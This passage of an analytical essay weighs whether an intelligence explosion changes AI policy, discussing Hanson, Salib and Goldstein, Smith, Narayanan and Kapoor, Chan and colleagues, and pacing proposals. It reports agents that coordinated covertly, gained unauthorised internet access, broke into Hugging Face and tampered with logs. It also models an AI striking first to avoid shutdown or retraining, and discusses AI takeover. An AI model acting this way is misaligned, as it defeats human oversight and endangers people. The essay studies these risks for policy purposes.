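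Hanson expects machines to honor their contracts with humans because breaking some contracts would undermine the rest. Human workers also have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. A machine will never be a retired human, but it may soon be obsolete. If each generation of AI lasts six months, a machine has a more urgent reason to protect the rights of the obsolete than a 25-year-old worker has to protect pensions. This is probably the best argument for Hanson's remedy in a fast explosion.

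This argument has a gap, because the machines could protect obsolete machines but not people. Colonial powers enforced contracts among their own citizens while taking other people's land. Trade did not prevent this. The forum discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* calls it "wildly mistaken" to think that European colonists traded little with Native Americans.

### The differences on Hanson's own list

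Hanson said that interesting work should explain how future conflicts between generations would differ from past ones, and he suggested several possible differences.

| Difference | Likely effect on conflict | Would a fast explosion bring it? |
|---|---|---|
| More generations alive at once, further apart in ability | More conflict | Yes |
| Direct copying of minds | Less, because copies keep the old values | Only among copies of one system |
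| Explicit encoding of values | Less, because values become easier to pass on | Not with today's machine learning |

At six months per generation, someone with forty years left to live would see eighty generations of machines. If each were 10% more intelligent than the last, as in the earlier example of Chalmers's chain, they would reach 100 times human intelligence in less than 25 years. Human grandparents have never had to deal with so many new generations or so large a gap in intelligence.

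Copying would help most if the machines were emulated human brains, as Hanson expects, because the copies would start with human values. An AI system can also copy itself, but in Good's loop it designs a different successor, whose values may differ too. Explicit encoding would help if engineers could write values into a system and read them back. Developers today train their systems instead, and mostly have to judge a system's values by its behavior.

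A fast explosion would therefore bring the difference that makes conflict worse, but might not bring the two that would make it milder. By Hanson's own standard, this makes the conflict interestingly different. He could reply that speed is the cause, and that he already expects an economy that doubles within months. That is fair, but the fast newcomers he expects are mostly copies of people.

Hanson conceded some of this in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from April 2023. It lists three ways in which a sudden takeoff by one AI would differ from ordinary change. The descendants would come from "metal and math" instead of parenting, the change would be much faster (implausibly so, he thinks), and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to preserve the property of obsolete humans. Even without a takeoff, he wrote, a peaceful retirement would be "far from assured"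 if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. That would be a hundredfold speed-up, and he expects change to become more than fifty times faster within about a century.

### Hanson's essays since 2023 and their critics

Hanson's essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) gives his fullest account of why powerful machines might leave us alone. Working adults could kill all the retirees today and take their property. He thinks they don't mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not because they are kind. A group that seized property would also have to worry that it had made further seizures easier and might be the next victim.

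The essay also updates Hanson's retirement plan. People could buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. Hanson advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. He expects competition to keep AIs' wages close to the cost of running them, because they would be so easy to copy, so owners would lose little by freeing them.

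The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson assumes too much. Companies will train AI systems to fit into the human economy, but this doesn't show that the systems will share human values. Laws that protect people may also stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. The retiree example has the same weakness, because the police and the army aren't a separate species that would profit from killing retirees.

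A commenter on Carlsmith's essay offered a better defence of Hanson. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but they never try, because they don't think of themselves as one side. AIs might be just as divided, and any AI that proposed a revolt to others would risk exposure. This is a serious objection to stories in which all AIs act together. But it holds only if there are many AIs with different aims and similar strength, and copies of a single system might not be different enough.

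*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical blog post from March 2023, complains that Hanson describes a world in which superhuman AI exists and hasn't killed us. Reaching such a world, the post says, would already prove its main fears wrong. Hanson expects us to reach it because he thinks three things are each rare: sudden large advances, advances that improve many abilities at once, and powerful secrets that stay within one project (quoted in the forum post *What are reasonable AI fears?*). A reader objected that self-improvement would link the first two. If each of the three had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, all three would happen together 1 time in 1,000. If instead the first always brought the second, they would happen together 1 time in 100.

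In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson goes further and calls human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" anything that passes on behaviour, and says that most such genes in humans have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. On his view, AIs that inherit our humour, music and laws will pass on those genes. He compares people who fear these AIs to people on Earth who ban space travel because settlers' descendants might outnumber them. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) accuses him of missing a basic distinction. Someone whose songs survive but whose children all die has certainly not done well by the standards of natural selection, which gave parents their instincts.

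Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used the comparison to criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson summarises it, the book argues that training tells us little about what a mind will want once it is much more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He objects that this proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants who change through selection or training. When some people told him that AI would change faster, he replied that he didn't see why clock time should matter compared with how much the creatures involved experience.

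But clock time matters a great deal to people who live through the change. Hanson's own comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon depended on this, since faster change causes more conflict only because human lives don't get shorter to match. If machines go through a thousand years of cultural change in ten, they may seem like our remote descendants while we are still alive.

Hanson's argument about values is stronger. If human values would drift until the future seemed worthless to us, preventing superintelligence wouldn't save what we care about. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable, but he points out that it gives people who care about the future a reason to control human descendants more, not to fear AI less. It also doesn't excuse killing. A commenter on the blog post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mocks the idea that we should accept "being murdered by SquiggleBots" because future people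 may not share our values.

The comparison with conflict between generations works well for changing values and for the gradual loss of wealth and influence to successors, which people have long had to accept, but it works badly for physical safety. The old are safe largely because the young are their relatives, expect to be old one day and live under the same police, and none of this is guaranteed with machines.

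### Giving the machines something to lose

Hanson's contracts would protect people from machines, and the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that contracts protect the machines too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. They have in mind systems that are at least as capable as people and have different goals from ours.

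Today such a system would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to be able to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would want to prevent that, so each side would have a reason to strike first. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

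A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But with small contracts, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time, either side could sue if the other cheated. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades the total passes the 5,000 that a surprise attack would bring.

The result depends heavily on how much each side values future trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with these payoffs, if each side values every trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking has a higher payoff. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AI that expects to stop needing people has a reason to discount future trades.

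Trust matters as well, because each side would still want to attack if it expected the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, trading is better only if the other side's chance of attacking is below one-half. If it is worth 5,001, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking better. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

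The proposal also works only if people have something worth buying, which was Chalmers's worry about payment. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason, even if it could do the work better itself. If the AI is short of energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the energy and let us starve.

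Critics think this exception covers too much. *AI alignment through comparative advantage* includes the objection that an AI, unlike a lawyer, does not have a fixed size. Another critic, in *Comparative advantage and AI*, notes that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, and does not cover whether killing the other party and taking its goods would bring a larger gain. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work was worth less than their feed. Salib and Goldstein can answer that war brings losses and risks, but these protect us only while we can still harm the machines.

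For that reason, they would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, or to copy themselves without oversight. They admit that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, with harsh penalties, and perhaps building an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. If the first AI considered for rights is already that powerful, they expect it to kill us whether or not it gets them.

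## Would an intelligence explosion change what people should do?

Laws that let AI systems own property and go to court would take years to write and test. There may be time for that if AI keeps improving at today's pace, but not if it makes years of progress in a few months. The argument for an intelligence explosion could therefore change what people should do about superintelligence, and how soon, even if they already expected it.

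### Noah Smith's doubts

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) doubts that an explosion would change what people should do. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he sees is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He thinks this may be the wrong discussion. He argues that steady progress will make AI superhuman in most domains within years anyway, and that an explosion may be impossible to tell apart from the progress we already see. He adds that slowing down to let safety research catch up would not help in a real explosion.

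The claim about steady progress is a short-range version of Hanson's trend objection. Smith extends recent AI progress by only a few years, while Hanson extended long-run growth by centuries, so Smith has to assume much less about how long the trend will last.

People should make different decisions if a danger is months away rather than years away. Suppose steady progress would take five years to produce an AI system that could help almost anyone design a dangerous virus. At ten times the pace, it would take six months. A government that expects either should want more vaccine factories, but if it has five years it can start building after the next election, and if it has six months it should have started already. An explosion matters for every precaution that takes between six months and five years, which includes many laws, factories and treaties.

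Smith has a point that an explosion would be hard to recognise, at least early on. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to detect a rough doubling there. A tenfold acceleration would be hard to miss, though, because a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. If outsiders can't recognise the early stages, governments have more reason to demand measurements from the companies.

### AI as a normal technology

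The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think people worry too much about an explosion, but for nearly the opposite reason from Smith, who expects superhuman AI soon with or without the loop. They expect people and institutions to take a long time to put even very capable AI to use. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without becoming anything like a separate species.

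Narayanan applied this view to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of the work Claude leads. He warned that handing tasks to AI doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating the process doesn't necessarily make progress faster, let alone explosive. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all of their code, yet he says they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users get better software. He expects something similar in research, with AI taking over every task that people can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work in between.

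Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things worse. They repeat the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) and call attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading "brittle" because such attempts depend on a single chokepoint. But they also warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may later have to use harsher and less effective measures.

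The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence soon, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a self-improvement loop within two to ten years would make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. The reply is reasonable for limits inside AI research, if the loop is strong enough. It is less convincing for limits outside it, since a drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years however clever its designer is.

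Narayanan doubts that an explosion is close, but he thinks a closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, is a better target for regulation than training compute or superintelligence itself. He thinks the human bottleneck in research is good because it gives people enough opportunities to check what the AI is doing. A closed loop would remove those opportunities. Extending a growth curve would not lead to this rule, so Good's mechanism adds something to the policy debate even for someone who rejects his forecast.

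### Chalmers's hundred people

In 2012, two of Chalmers's commentators already thought people shouldn't spend much time on an intelligence explosion because other dangers were more important. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet.

Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He wanted a hundred people to work on the singularity even if it had only a 1% chance of happening, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He conceded that thinking about the singularity might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could judge that without doing a good deal of it first.

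This is a convincing defence of research, because a hundred salaries are a tiny expense for the world, but it doesn't justify expensive measures as easily. A precaution that is useful only in an explosion is worth its cost if the harm prevented, multiplied by the chance of an explosion, is larger than the cost. At a 1% chance, the harm prevented has to be more than a hundred times the cost, and at 50%, more than twice the cost. Someone who wants to halt all training of advanced AI therefore has to show either that an explosion is much more likely than Chalmers assumed or that halting would prevent an enormous harm, such as human extinction.

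The reply doesn't answer Smith's objection either. He argues that thinking about an explosion leads to the wrong priorities, not that an explosion is too unlikely to think about.

### Three dangers of going too fast

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI is the first author. They define an explosion as a sharp speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. This definition requires a sudden acceleration, which Chalmers's four-line argument does not, but it doesn't require machines as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

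Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Using estimates of the returns parameter *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, they also find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. That condition is demanding, since nobody knows whether a shortage of computing power would slow progress.

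The first danger they describe is that AI would improve faster than society can adapt. The danger is greatest where AI speeds up an attack more than the defence. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while workers have to make and transport a vaccine and inject people one at a time. In computer security, both sides could move at the speed of AI, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

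Another danger is that people would lose control of AI research as they took less part in it. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This happened without an explosion, so it supports Smith's view that ordinary progress is dangerous enough. An explosion would make such incidents harder to handle, because people would have less time to learn from one before more capable AI arrived.

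They also fear that an explosion would weaken the checks on power within and between countries, which work only while nobody can vastly outthink everybody else. A country that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack first. This worry depends heavily on there being an explosion, because steady progress gives a rival time to catch up.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain this is. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give society some warning. AI could also speed up safety research.

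### A century in ten years

To convey what rapid change would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arrived within ten years of 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by the middle of 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having only 24 hours to decide would have led to a much riskier choice.

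Faster technological progress would cause trouble because human thought and elections would keep their old speed. If everything sped up equally, including people, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with another version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They consider a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. This forecast doesn't depend on a self-improvement loop. Their conservative scenario has no such loop in software, and the largest training runs have stopped growing. Total AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over ten years, because companies keep adding chips and running their models more efficiently. In their simple model, which ignores the need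 for physical experiments, a century of progress requires only about a 600-fold increase. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, but the increase in the conservative scenario is still about a thousand times larger than that.

This supports Smith's argument and counts against the view that the case for preparation depends on an explosion. If the calculation is right, fairly steady growth in the supply of AI labour is enough to transform technology, and most of the preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend would be sensible whether or not AI progress accelerates. Narayanan would reject the calculation's assumption that more research effort means faster progress.

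MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave every future problem to superintelligent AI, because some will arrive before there is any superintelligence we can trust. For example, AI might be able to design a disease before it can reliably stop one. They also argue that some solutions are possible only beforehand, such as agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives. Countries have a reason to sign these while nobody knows who will lead, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to.

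Their other suggestions for immediate work include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions, and removing rules that would needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. They also want lawyers and philosophers to start working on questions that sound remote, such as the rights of digital minds and who may claim resources in space.

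### What a six-month lead is worth

The effect of an explosion on power is easiest to see with two competitors. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, American labs are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. So suppose one developer is six months ahead of another.

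Under steady progress, the leader always has what the follower will have in six months. If research instead becomes ten times as fast once a developer's AI reaches a certain level, the leader speeds up six months before the follower does. The table shows the lead in months of progress at the old pace.

| Time since the leader reached the level | Lead under steady progress | Lead with tenfold acceleration |
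|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 33 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 60 months |

After six months the follower speeds up too and the lead stops growing, but by then it equals five years of progress at the old pace. For comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent, while those of early 2023, about four years later, had broader knowledge than any living person.

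A gradual acceleration has much the same effect. Chan and colleagues' estimate roughly suggests that the pace would rise smoothly to ten times its old level over a year and a half. If it does, and the follower goes through the same change six months later, the leader will be ahead by about three and a half years of progress at the old pace when the year and a half ends, and by five years after another six months.

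The follower is never more than six months behind by the calendar. If the two developers are competing to sell software, half a year may not matter much. But in a war, a country has to fight with the weapons it has that day, and a five-year advantage in AI could decide the outcome if the country can turn it into weapons quickly enough. Leaked methods would shrink the gap, as Hanson would expect. The calculation somewhat supports the claim that one project could outgrow its rivals, but only if the tenfold acceleration lasts for months.

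### Which proposals need an explosion

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Policies can be separated in a similar way. Many proposals make sense as long as AI keeps becoming more capable, while others make sense only if its progress suddenly speeds up.

| Proposal | Useful under steady progress? | What an explosion would change |
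|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors inside AI companies | Yes | They would have weeks to act on what they find |
| Vaccine production and other defences against AI-assisted attacks | Yes | There would be less time to build them |
| Emergency plans for mass job losses | Yes | Officials would need them much sooner |
| Spreading chips and AI access among many countries | Partly | A small lead could become a decisive one |
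| A limit on how fast capability may rise | Hardly | Companies would run into the limit |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | A little | Each wait would hold back far more progress |
| A ban on self-improvement without people | Yes, to preserve human control | It would block the fastest form of the loop |

Auditors are a good example of a policy that would help with or without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest placing them permanently inside AI companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations. The auditors could report how much of the research AI does and how quickly the models improve. They would be useful under steady progress because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. If an explosion began, they would be the people most likely to notice it in time.

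According to Anthropic's Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (2026), the think tank RAND similarly advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold. Its recommendations include ways to find out what AI systems at home and abroad can do, and plans for responding to crises. This is sensible advice for anyone who can't decide between Smith and Chan, but it leaves open when a government should use those options.

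The ban on fully autonomous self-improvement is the hardest to classify. OpenAI, in a statement that Narayanan quotes, says that it is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. A ban would preserve human oversight even if self-improvement were slow, so the case for it doesn't require an explosion. But a ban might not prevent one. If people still had to do a tenth of the research at their old pace and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast without breaking the ban.

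### Speed limits and waiting periods

Proposals to directly control the pace of AI progress depend most on the argument for an explosion. Chan and colleagues, in their summary for policymakers, recommend "a speed limit on capabilities growth", which is similar to Ord's idea of a monthly limit. If a government set the limit at twice the present pace, sceptics should have little objection, since they expect steady progress that would never reach it.

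A twofold limit would be difficult to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up were above or below two depending on the method, so a company near the limit could probably find a method that put it under the limit. If the measuring period were short, the jump at Claude Mythos Preview would have broken the limit, even though Anthropic attributes the jump mostly to human research.

A waiting period is easier to check because it requires dates instead of a measure of intelligence. Its best-known supporter is Amodei (2026), who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible laws, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a model with much greater capabilities to improve future leading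 models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait.

The stronger the loop, the more work a company loses by waiting to use a new model. Suppose that a new model would make research 10% faster than the old one. A company that waited 90 days to use it would lose the equivalent of nine days' work at the old speed. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 90 days' work, and if it would make research ten times as fast, 810 days' work. So a waiting period slows ordinary progress a little and an explosion a great deal, whether or not people agree beforehand on which is coming.

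Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days and may lengthen the wait later. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh reports that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

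In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that an explosion passes through six generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days. Over the same six generations, the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks even those would be too little, and that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

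Smith claims that slowing down would not help in a real explosion. He is right about modest slowdowns. If research is going ten times as fast as before and companies cut the pace by a fifth, what used to be a year's progress takes six and a half weeks instead of about five, and the extra time is too short to help a parliament. A strict limit could help because it could bring research back to a pace people can follow.

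The value of waiting also depends on who does the safety research. If AI systems could do it ten times as fast as people, they could do 140 days of human work in 14 days, so each day of waiting would be worth more in an explosion than it is now. But Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem. If people have to check the results themselves, they still have only 14 days to do so, and Smith's doubt is justified.

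### Who would set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing every company down would help preserve the existing order, which benefits the leader.

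That suspicion is reasonable under steady progress. But in an explosion, the followers would benefit most from a limit, because it would stop a six-month lead from growing into a five-year one. Chan and colleagues worry more about governments, which could use a badly designed rule to slow down every company except a favoured one. In the comparison above, that company could gain four and a half years on its rivals in six months.

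Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. If a developer with a six-month lead stops alone, it loses that lead in six months. If progress is steady, its competitor is then roughly as strong and pulls ahead slowly. If an explosion is close, the competitor may start one first and be years ahead before the cautious developer can respond. The prospect of an explosion therefore makes both racing and stopping alone more dangerous. This makes an agreement more valuable, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Chan and colleagues want tools for checking compliance ready in advance, because once an explosion has begun, even a few months could be too long to spend developing them.
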